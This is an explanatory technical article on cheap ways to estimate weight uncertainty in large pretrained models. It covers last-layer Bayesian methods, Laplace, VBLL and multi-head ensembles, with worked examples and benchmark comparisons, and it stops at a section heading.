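# Low-cost uncertainty over the weights of large pretrained networks

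## Averaging over weights and what it costs for a large model

A neural network computes its predictions using numbers called weights, which are fitted to data during training. Large language models have billions of weights. A developer sets them in a long and expensive stage called pretraining, and users then adapt the model to a task in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning. Uncertainty methods try to measure how much a prediction depends on the particular weights that training happened to produce. The low-cost methods use the same large pretrained part, called the backbone, for every prediction and vary only a small set of weights.

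Weights need to vary because data seldom determines them uniquely. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that many weight settings of a modern network fit the training examples about equally well but represent different hypotheses about them. Two such settings can agree on every training example and still make different predictions on a new input. Ordinary training returns only one of these settings, and a run with another random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of examples, would have returned a different one.

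### The average and its partial form

The Bayesian remedy is to use all the guesses. Write θ for the weights, D for the data, x for a new input and y for a possible label. The posterior p(θ|D) is the probability distribution over weight settings after seeing the data, and the prediction is

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Marginalization over weights means averaging the predictions of all weight settings, with each prediction counted in proportion to its setting's posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as a crude special case that replaces the posterior with a spike at one setting, θ̂, so the average reduces to p(y|x,θ̂). Averaging gains almost nothing if the posterior is narrow and predictions hardly change across it, so the case for averaging rests on the claim that the posteriors of large networks are wide and varied.

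Nobody can compute the integral over the weights for a network of useful size. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) equates it with an ensemble of uncountably many networks. In practice, people average the predictions from M weight settings, (1/M) Σ p(y|x,θₘ), and methods differ in how they obtain these settings.

The best-known answer is the deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks separately, five by default, and averaged their output probabilities. Each network had different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the examples. They trained every member on the full dataset because resampling the data for each member made results worse, since a resampled set holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. They presented the method as an alternative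 to Bayesian methods, but Wilson and Izmailov later argued that it approximates the integral better than many methods called Bayesian. The members come from separate runs and can reach quite different solutions.

Now split θ into the backbone weights θ₀ and a small remainder φ. The full average becomes a double integral:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ [ ∫ p(y|x,θ₀,φ) p(φ|θ₀,D) dφ ] p(θ₀|D) dθ₀

Partial marginalization keeps the inner integral and puts a single value, θ̂₀, in place of the outer one:

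p(y|x,D) ≈ ∫ p(y|x,θ̂₀,φ) p(φ|θ̂₀,D) dφ

The backbone is then frozen, so it stays the same through later training and across samples. The average therefore leaves out every explanation of the data that would need a different backbone, including any that the pretraining corpus supports equally well. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) write the partial integral with D as the fine-tuning set alone. They say it still captures uncertainty in the full weight space. This is true in the sense that a random φ can shift large weight matrices, but every shift starts from the same θ̂₀.

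### Measuring disagreement

If all members make the same prediction, averaging them changes nothing, so the field needs a measure of how much they differ. The usual one starts from entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Let pₘ be the prediction of member m and p̄ the average of all M. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is here

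KL(pₘ‖p̄) = Σ pₘ(y) log₂ pₘ(y) − Σ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Take the mean of both sides over the members. The first sum turns into minus the mean member entropy. The second, with its minus sign, turns into H(p̄), because the pₘ average to p̄. Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

Total entropy is thus the mean member entropy plus a disagreement term. This term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much learning the true label would, on average, reduce our uncertainty about the weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used it to choose which inputs to label next, and named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high only when total entropy is high and mean member entropy is low, meaning that the members are each fairly confident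 but make different predictions.

Suppose three members give one of two classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, with a mean of 0.65, which leaves about 0.35 bits of disagreement. If all three members instead give 0.5, the average and total entropy are the same, but the mean member entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. A user who sees only the averaged probability cannot tell these cases apart.

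Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the division between epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could remove, and noise in the world is a modelling convention that shifts with the chosen class of models and features. The disagreement term can also miss some epistemic uncertainty, because members can share an error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that such an error is included in the mean member entropy instead.

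The same algebra shows what a frozen backbone does to the measure. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(y; θ₀,φ) = I(y; θ₀) + I(y; φ|θ₀)

A partial method cannot compute the first term and evaluates the second at only one backbone. For example, the data might support two backbones equally, where every φ fitted on the first gives some class a probability of 0.9 and every φ fitted on the second gives that class 0.1. The full average is then 0.5, with 0.53 bits of disagreement. A partial method that fixes the first backbone gives 0.9 and no disagreement. Much of the dispute over uncertainty methods that use little compute is about how often real backbones behave like this, which is an empirical question.

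### Scoring the probabilities

Most papers in this area judge a method by two scores. One is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct label, usually averaged over a test set. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives an NLL of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true conditional probabilities minimise its expected value.

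The other score measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a well-calibrated model, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A low ECE alone does not show that a model is useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a language model would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless if it ignored its input and always output the overall frequencies of tokens (the word fragments that such models predict).

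Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence with very little compute, so it is the baseline for methods that need more. A classifier computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them to probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided all logits by one number T, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out examples. A T above 1 makes the model less confident on every input, but it doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting T took a fraction of a second and reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

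Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number, so two inputs with the same logits get the same probabilities, even if one has an inherently random label and the other is a case where rival explanations of the data conflict. Disagreement between ensemble members can in principle distinguish the two. ECE and NLL do not directly measure this disagreement when computed from the averaged probabilities, so a method that scores no better than temperature scaling on both may or may not carry extra information.

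### What ten samples cost

A model with 8 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, so ten copies take up 160 GB. A deep ensemble of ten such models, in the original sense, would also require ten pretraining runs. Fine-tuning ten full copies of a single released model avoids the repeated pretraining, but the copies still take up 160 GB and share the same starting point.

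Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of the storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and added a trainable product BA, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. A starts random and B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. The adapter has r(d + k) parameters. At rank 8 and width 4096, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses for illustration, the adapter has 8 × 8192 = 65,536 parameters, which is 1/256 of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

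If the 8-billion-weight model has 32 layers and carries adapters on two such matrices in each, one set of adapters has 4.2 million parameters and takes up about 8 MB. Ten sets add 84 MB to the 16 GB of the backbone. Published figures are of the same order. Hu and colleagues put the storage for 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) uses a 13-billion-weight model that takes up 25 GB on disk, with about 30 MB for each adapter.

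Averaging over weights takes computation as well as storage. A forward pass is the computation that carries an input through the network to a prediction, and M samples of the random weights can share it only up to the first layer where they differ. If a fraction s of the work comes before that layer, M samples require the computation of s + M(1 − s) passes. Adapters in the first layer make s nearly zero, so ten samples need about ten passes even though the backbone is stored in memory only once. With adapters only in the last 4 of 32 layers, ten samples would need about 2.1 passes. Random weights in the head alone allow the most sharing. The head is the small output part of the network that turns the backbone's features, the vector of numbers computed for an input, into predictions. The backbone computes the features once, and every sampled head reuses them.

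When a model predicts text, the size of its head depends on how many outputs it scores. With 4096 features, a head that scores four possible answers has 16,384 weights, while one that scores a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 524 million, about a fifteenth of the whole model. The table compares the options on these assumptions, counting work as the number of weights an input passes through.

| Where ten samples differ | Memory at 16 bits | Work, in single full passes |
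|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (ten full copies) | 160 GB | 10 |
| Adapters in every layer | 16.1 GB | about 10 |
| Ten heads over 128,000 tokens | 25.4 GB | about 1.6 |
| Ten heads over four answers | 15 GB | just under 1 |

So adapters need the least memory for open-ended text, and heads need less computation in every case. Wang and colleagues write that a large LoRA ensemble needs almost the same computational overhead as the original model. That is true of memory and loading time, but the arithmetic of prediction still grows with the number of members. Adding BA into W₀ in advance avoids any delay from the adapter, but Hu and colleagues note that it also makes it hard to batch inputs meant for different adapters. Measured running time and memory use depend on such choices as well as on these counts.

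Gillis and Trappenberg sort the field's methods similarly, by how a method produces varied predictions and how much of the network varies. The computing resources needed generally increase with both the number of separately trained members and the share of the network that differs between them. In their judgement, the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from the most resource-intensive methods, which use separate members that differ throughout the network.

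### The safety motive and the rival positions

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that estimates probabilities and could veto the dangerous actions of other systems. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one predicts that an action will do harm, they want the probability of harm averaged over both, whereas ordinary training may settle arbitrarily on one. They average over causal theories, and they state that these come from a neural network, not from a distribution over neural networks. A second network learns to output the averaged probabilities. At the global optimum of training, each query has one correct answer, but they concede that the trained network will not reach that optimum. It is still a single weight setting and will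 make errors. To account for these errors, they suggest putting confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and using a stricter threshold for action where the interval is wide. They call this uncertainty "computational", because more computation could reduce it, and they leave open which method should supply the intervals. An ensemble of full networks would take a lot of compute at that scale, so a method that needs less would be useful if it worked.

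Four designs aim to estimate uncertainty over the weights with little computation. The one that needs the fewest resources puts a probability distribution over the last layer only. Another trains several heads on one backbone. A third uses low-rank adapters, either as an ensemble or with a distribution over the weights of a single adapter. The fourth, the epinet, is a small added network whose output varies with a random index, so drawing new indices yields new predictions from the same features.

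The view opposed to all four is that ensemble members must branch before pretraining ends. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that the differences between language models shrink predictably as the models share more of their training before branching, and they infer that LoRA ensembles, which branch last, are markedly less diverse. Wang and colleagues recognized this risk in 2023, when they wrote that a common pretrained start removes an important source of randomness, but they still found better accuracy and calibration.

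Another objection is that those gains may be mostly better calibration. Samplawski and colleagues observe that on many of the usual test sets fine-tuning barely improves the model, that Bayesian adaptation there amounts to "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process", and that temperature scaling is often competitive. They built their benchmark around harder tasks to find out where the Bayesian methods help. This objection can be tested by comparing the methods with temperature scaling on decisions that a single rescaled probability cannot improve. Testing whether a shared backbone suppresses disagreement requires a different comparison, between ensembles that share a backbone and separately pretrained models.

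## A probability distribution over the last layer only

The last linear layer is the smallest set of weights that researchers commonly treat as random. Training gives the backbone features from which a linear head can predict the answer, so the last layer only has to perform linear or logistic regression. Bayesian inference is exact for linear regression and nearly exact for logistic regression, and both need just one pass through the backbone. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, cite earlier work in which last-layer models performed comparably to more complex Bayesian ones. They acknowledge that these models cover only the uncertainty in the output layer. Researchers who use them are betting that, with good features, this captures most of the benefit for almost no extra computation.

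### Bayesian regression on fixed features

Write φ for the features of an input and w for the weights of the head. (The partial integral in the previous section used φ for the random weights; from here on it means the features.) For a single numerical output the model is

y = wᵀφ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

and the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S₀. Stack the training features into a matrix F, one row per example, and the training outputs into a vector Y. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

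−‖Y − Fw‖² / (2σ²) − ½ wᵀS₀⁻¹w

This is quadratic in w, and a density whose logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian. Collecting terms gives its covariance Σ and its mean w̄:

Σ⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + FᵀF/σ²  and  w̄ = ΣFᵀY/σ²

For a new input, wᵀφ is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian as well. Its mean is w̄ᵀφ and its variance is φᵀΣφ. The noise adds σ², and the full prediction is

y ~ N(w̄ᵀφ, φᵀΣφ + σ²)

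The term φᵀΣφ is the epistemic part. Given the frozen features and the assumed noise, nothing here is an approximation.

Suppose there are two features, the prior covariance is the identity matrix, the noise variance is 1, and the training set has 99 observations, all at φ = (1,0). Then FᵀF = diag(99, 0), so Σ⁻¹ = diag(100, 1) and Σ = diag(0.01, 1). The epistemic variance is 0.01 at (1,0). At (0,1), it keeps its prior value of 1 because there are no observations in that direction. Adding the noise variance gives predictive variances of 1.01 and 2.

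The outputs Y appear in the mean but not in Σ. With σ² fixed in advance, the observations affect Σ only through their positions in feature space, so the variance at (1,0) would still be 0.01 even if the 99 outputs had differed widely. An unfamiliar input that the backbone maps to (1,0) also gets a variance of 0.01, a failure known as feature collapse.

### The Laplace approximation for a classifier

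A classifier's probabilities are not Gaussian, so the exact formula no longer applies. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) revives the Laplace approximation, an 18th-century method that keeps most of the formula. The accompanying software library treats only the last layer's weights as random by default, and it works on a network that someone else has already trained.

The procedure starts with the trained weights ŵ. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This penalty is the negative log of a zero-mean Gaussian prior, so the trained weights are at a peak of the posterior.

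Next comes the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises around ŵ. The slope at the peak is zero, so a second-order expansion of the loss leaves only a quadratic term, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix. For two classes and a prior variance γ² the result is

Σ⁻¹ = γ⁻²I + ∑ₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ

where pₙ is the trained model's probability for one of the classes on training example n. This is the regression formula with pₙ(1 − pₙ) in place of 1/σ². An example on which the model is undecided contributes with a factor of 0.25, and one that it classifies with probability 0.99 contributes with a factor of about 0.01. If all 99 examples at (1,0) belong to one class and γ² is 1, the trained weight comes out at 3.35, every pₙ is 0.966, and the variance at (1,0) is 0.24, compared with 0.01 in the regression. A network that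 fits its training set with near certainty leaves little curvature, and then the width of the posterior depends mostly on the choice of γ². Daxberger and colleagues recommend tuning it, either on held-out data or by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior.

The logit is linear in w, so a Gaussian over w gives a Gaussian over the logit, with mean m = ŵᵀφ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. For earlier layers this step would require a linear approximation of the network, but for the last layer it is exact. The remaining step is to average the probabilities over that Gaussian. With many classes, one can sample logits, apply the softmax to each sample and take the mean. For two classes there is a good closed form, the probit approximation:

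p ≈ s( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where s is the logistic function. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when v is 0, 0.97 when v is 1 and 0.77 when v is 25. The formula amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every input. Whether the extra flexibility helps depends on whether v is large for the right inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

Theory guarantees that a distribution over the last layer helps somewhat on inputs far from the origin. A ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z), is piecewise linear. If an input x is scaled to δx, then once δ is large enough the input stays within one linear piece, where the features equal δa + b for fixed vectors a and b. The logit of an ordinary head with weight vector w then grows in magnitude linearly with δ unless wᵀa is exactly zero, so the predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent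 this, because the logit still grows after being divided by a fixed T.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian distribution over the weights removes this arbitrarily high confidence, and they extend the result to a Gaussian over the last layer alone. A short calculation for two classes shows why. Draw w from N(μ, Σ). Far along the line, each sampled head is certain of one class, and the sign of wᵀa determines which. The averaged probability of a class therefore tends to the share of heads that choose it, which is

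G( μᵀa / √(aᵀΣa) )

with G the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the limiting confidence is at most G(‖μ‖/√λ), which is below 1 for any input direction.

The calculation requires fixed ReLU features and a Gaussian with nonzero variance in every direction. It shows that confidence has a ceiling below 1, but the ceiling can be very close to 1. Confidence fades only in directions where the training data left the head uncertain. For example, suppose a head has mean (1,0) and the covariance from the worked example, diag(0.01, 1). If the features grow along (0,1), the confidence tends to 0.5. If they grow along (1,0), it tends to G(10), which differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²².

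Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that being "a bit Bayesian" is sufficient for calibrated uncertainty. The bound supports a weaker conclusion, because capping confidence in the limit does not make stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The limit also concerns inputs of ever larger magnitude, but pixel values lie in a fixed range, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object may be far from that limit. The theorem has little bearing on most current language models, because they rescale their features to a standard size just before the head, which already keeps the logits bounded.

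### Training the distribution directly

Laplace adds its Gaussian after training. Harrison and colleagues instead learn one by gradient descent, in a method they call Variational Bayesian Last Layers (VBLL). The natural objective would be the marginal likelihood, but its gradient requires the whole dataset at once, and flexible features can overfit it and leave the posterior too narrow. VBLL maximises a lower bound on it that splits into separate terms for each example. With T examples, a candidate posterior q = N(w̄, Σ) and a prior p(w), the regression version is

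(1/T) ∑ₜ [ log N(yₜ | w̄ᵀφₜ, σ²) − φₜᵀΣφₜ/(2σ²) ] − (1/T) KL(q‖p)

The expression in square brackets is the usual measure of fit minus a penalty on the variance at each training point. The KL term pulls q towards the prior. In the worked example, the penalty reduces the variance at (1,0) to 0.01. Nothing penalises the variance at (0,1), so the KL term keeps it at 1. If the features are fixed, the q that maximises the objective is the exact posterior.

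In classification the average of the log-softmax over Gaussian logits has no closed form. The average of exp(z) does: it is exp(m + v/2) for a logit with mean m and variance v. Replacing the awkward average with this one, by Jensen's inequality, gives each example with label y the score

m_y − log ∑ₖ exp(mₖ + vₖ/2)

where the sum is over classes. Setting every vₖ to zero recovers the ordinary cross-entropy score, so the training code hardly changes. Uncertainty in any logit raises the sum and lowers the score. No sampling takes place during training, but the bound is no longer tight, so the method exchanges sampling noise for a bias. At prediction time this version still samples logits, at little cost. The backbone can learn together with the distribution or stay frozen while only the head trains; the frozen variant is the one that fits a shared pretrained model.

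Harrison and colleagues say the method adds almost no computation. Each class has its own covariance matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of features. With 4096 features and four possible answers, the matrices hold 67 million numbers, less than 1% of the number of weights in an 8-billion-weight model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens instead of four answers, they would hold 2.1 trillion numbers. ResNet-50, an image network with about 26 million weights, has 2048 features and would need 4.2 billion numbers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large set of labelled photographs.

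The alternative is a diagonal covariance, which stores one variance per weight and takes about as much memory as the head itself. It can lose the difference between directions with many observations and directions with none. If we rotate the worked example so that all 99 observations lie at (1,1)/√2, the exact posterior still has variance 0.01 in that direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, (1,−1)/√2. The best diagonal solution has a variance of 1/50.5, or about 0.02, for each weight, so it assigns about 0.02 to both directions, even though there are no observations in the second.

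Last-layer dropout uses no covariances. Gillis and Trappenberg group it with the methods that sample at prediction time. The user sets each feature to zero with probability r, multiplies the others by 1/(1 − r), computes the logits and repeats with a new random selection. The variance of a logit is then r/(1 − r) times ∑ᵢ wᵢ²φᵢ², which depends on the size of the weights and only indirectly on the amount of data. In the original worked example, weight decay leaves the second weight at zero because no observation used it. Dropout therefore gives a variance of zero at (0,1), where the exact variance is 1, and all the sampled heads give the same logit for an input unlike any in the training set.

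### Comparisons with ensembles of full networks

Harrison and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet-28-10, a standard image network. The VBLL rows below are for the classifier described above.

| Method | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.941 | 0.107 | 80.4% |
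| Last-layer Laplace | 0.133 | 0.010 | 1.048 | 0.210 | 80.4% |
| VBLL, frozen backbone | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.831 | 0.063 | 80.7% |
| VBLL, backbone trained too | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.913 | 0.040 | 80.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.674 | 0.041 | 82.5% |

On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace closes about 85% of the gap in NLL between the single network and the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it is worse than the single network, and the frozen VBLL head does best of the last-layer methods, closing about 40% of the gap. Ensembles also improve accuracy on CIFAR-100 by two points, which no last-layer method matches. These comparisons don't include temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter and may improve ECE as much as the last-layer methods do.

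The regression results are less favourable. The ensemble has a better mean NLL than VBLL on all six small tabular datasets, narrowly on some (2.70 against 2.73 for power-plant output) and widely on others (0.35 against 1.29 for the drag on yacht hulls). VBLL beats the single network on four of the six. VBLL does better on a toy decision problem, in which a learner repeatedly samples a head and uses its prediction to choose among five actions. At one of the harder settings, VBLL's cumulative regret (the reward lost relative to perfect choices) is 4.8% of a random player's, compared with 9.0% for the best baseline. The baselines for this problem are other Bayesian linear models and do not include an ensemble.

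A later test puts the Laplace result for CIFAR-10 in doubt. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.70 for last-layer Laplace on the same dataset, where Harrison and colleagues had found 0.010. Accuracy was 93%, so an ECE that large can only come from low confidence. The average confidence must have been around 23%, when blind guessing gives 10%. ECE was between 0.66 and 0.75 on all four of the paper's datasets. A Gaussian that is far too wide would produce this pattern. Its width depends heavily on γ² when the network fits its training data well, so the tuning of γ² is a plausible cause.

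The same overly wide posteriors ranked inputs well by uncertainty. Villecroze and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities across sampled heads, and used it to separate test images from those of another dataset. They scored the separation by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where guessing scores 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar one, last-layer Laplace scored 0.94 and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.91. With the datasets swapped, they scored 0.92 and 0.97 respectively. These results are the best evidence here that disagreement among sampled heads can help identify unfamiliar inputs even when the heads' averaged probabilities are nearly useless.

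Villecroze and colleagues tried to improve on the Gaussian over the last-layer weights by replacing it with a normalizing flow, a learned distribution that can take almost any shape. The flow was well calibrated, but it did not consistently outperform the simpler methods, and they report that it performs worse than ensembles. The limited gain is some evidence that the shape of the distribution is not the main constraint.

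### The 2026 probly benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, benchmarking more than 20 methods in the software package *probly*. They trained every ImageNet model for a further 20 epochs from the same pretrained ResNet-50, and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. In selective prediction, the model abstains on the inputs with the highest total uncertainty, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over abstention rates. The AUROC columns use each method's measure of epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement term for VBLL, Laplace and ensembles) and show averages over datasets very unlike the training images.

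| Method | Selective prediction, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.919 |
| VBLL | 0.917 | 0.708 | 0.994 | 0.861 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |

VBLL is worse than the single network at recognising unfamiliar images on both datasets. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues used the diagonal covariance, which can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar directions, as the rotated example shows. This may explain some of the ImageNet result, but it can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where they used full covariance matrices.

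Harrison and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Their jointly trained VBLL distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.947 for the ensemble. But they scored VBLL's uncertainty by the highest averaged class probability, while Hofman and colleagues used disagreement among sampled heads. The two studies also used different networks and test images, so their results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that VBLL improves the averaged probabilities more than it produces informative disagreement.

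Laplace nearly equals the ensemble on ImageNet, scoring 0.821 to the ensemble's 0.820. Two details weaken this result as evidence for using only the last layer. Hofman and colleagues do not state which weights their Laplace approximation covered, although the library they cite defaults to the last layer. All ten ensemble members also started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made the ensemble less diverse. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from different random weights, the ensemble scores 0.928 and Laplace scores 0.901. Temperature scaling alone raises the single network's ImageNet score to 0.803, more than halfway to the ensemble's.

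The benchmark also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. On CIFAR-10, the single network's average accuracy over the rounds was 0.794 with random examples and 0.815 when it chose those where its top two classes were closest. When choosing by total uncertainty, VBLL reached 0.822, Laplace 0.775 and the ensemble 0.843. This is a respectable result for VBLL, which trains one network while the ensemble trains ten, but it did not hold on tabular data. On one of the two tabular datasets, VBLL scored 0.779 with the same rule, well below the single network's 0.875 with random examples. Most other methods also scored below random choice on that dataset.

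Training an ensemble on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a single model. Hofman and colleagues still recommend deep ensembles to users who need good performance on every task. For users with less compute, they suggest a method that measures how densely the training data cover each region of feature space, rather than one that puts a distribution over the last layer.

### Tests on large pretrained models

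Only one of these comparisons used a large pretrained model. Harrison and colleagues took features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and trained heads on 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 labelled film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. With few labels, the VBLL heads had clearly lower NLL and ECE than an ordinary small network on the same features. Uncertainty about the head ought to matter most when labels are scarce, since ten examples leave most directions in feature space unobserved.

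The only baseline was the ordinary small network. The experiment didn't include a temperature-scaled head, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from simply correcting the network's confidence. It also didn't compare separately pretrained language models, which would have shown how much uncertainty lay in the features themselves. Hofman and colleagues ran other experiments with a language model, but those measure how much the meaning of its sampled answers varies and include no last-layer method.

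## Several output heads on one shared backbone

A Gaussian over the last layer has a single peak. Suppose the data support values of some weight near +3 and near −3 but rule out everything in between. A Gaussian fitted at one value misses the other, and one wide enough to cover both is densest at 0, where the network fits badly. Two ensemble members could take one value each. People who favour multi-head designs, in which each head is an ensemble member, start from this advantage.

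Proponents of a shared backbone also argue that ensemble members need to differ only near the output. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) argues that the early layers of image networks learn simple, generic features that vary little between models, so an ensemble wastes memory by storing them several times. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that deep ensembles are unnecessary because one network with several heads is flexible enough to give diverse predictions.

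### How much the members share

Lee and colleagues proposed the TreeNet, in which the members share the first few layers and then split into independent branches. Five members that branch halfway through the network take as much compute as three full passes.

Lee and colleagues varied the branching point in two early image networks trained on ImageNet. An ensemble of five networks similar to AlexNet reached 59.5% accuracy when its members were trained separately. Branching after the first convolutional layer gave 59.6%, after the third 58.4%, and after the fifth 55.3%, which is below the single network's 56.8%. With four members of Network in Network, every branching point gave between 65.5% and 65.7%, compared with 64.1% for separate networks. Individual branches were two to three points more accurate than separately trained members, so at least part of the gain came from better members,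 and ensemble accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the members disagree.

In *Divergent Ensemble Networks*, Chandorkar and Kharbanda (2024) ran a small test of how much branches disagree. They trained a network whose branches split after one shared layer on handwritten digits, then showed it letters. The variance between branches was 0.0375, close to the 0.0406 between separate networks, at about a fifth of the running time.

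BatchEnsemble shares more. In this method, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced, all members use the same weight matrix W in each layer, and member i adds two vectors of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Member i rescales the layer's inputs by rᵢ, applies the shared W, and rescales the outputs by sᵢ. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each member adds 8,192 numbers to the shared 16.8 million. Four members add about 10% to the parameters of a ResNet-32.

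Each member sends a differently scaled input through W, so the multiplication is repeated for every member and the arithmetic grows with M. A chip with spare capacity can run the members in parallel, and Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up over four separate networks. Their claim that the method adds almost no computation therefore depends on the hardware.

Rank-one factors suit a pretrained model because setting them all to 1 gives back the original network. Wen and colleagues used a similar approach in lifelong learning, where a network is trained on a series of tasks. They trained W only on the first task, then trained only the vectors on each later task. On a version of CIFAR-100 divided into tasks, this did about as well as a method that enlarges the network for every task. *Plex* (2022), short for "pretrained large model extensions", later applied efficient ensemble methods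 to large pretrained models to make them more reliable.

The multi-input multi-output network, or MIMO, makes M predictions in one forward pass. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, widened the input layer to take M images at once and gave the network M heads. During training the M images are unrelated and head m has to classify image m, so each head learns to ignore features of the other images, which don't help it. At test time the user feeds in the same image M times and averages the M outputs. For a Wide ResNet-28-10 this adds 0.03% to the parameters and 0.01% to the arithmetic. They found that almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs, so the network had in effect split into M subnetworks.

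Dividing the network this way leaves less capacity for each member, so the members get worse as M grows. Havasi and colleagues expect a network to have room for about three or four, since pruning can remove 70–80% of its connections without harming it. MIMO also has to train the whole network on mixed inputs, so it can't use a frozen backbone that was pretrained on single inputs.

The design that needs the least compute freezes the backbone and fits K linear heads to its features. Havasi and colleagues compared members' predictions on CIFAR-10 across these designs, but they trained the backbone of their simple multi-head network together with its heads.

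| Design | What each member owns | Work for M members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Everything | M passes | High |
| MIMO | Input weights, a head and its share of the units | About 1 pass | As high as separate networks |
| TreeNet | The last block of layers and a head | Between 1 and M passes | Lower, with correlated predictions |
| BatchEnsemble | Two vectors in every layer | About M passes | Lower, with correlated predictions |
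| Simple heads | A head | About 1 pass | Almost none |

### Why heads converge

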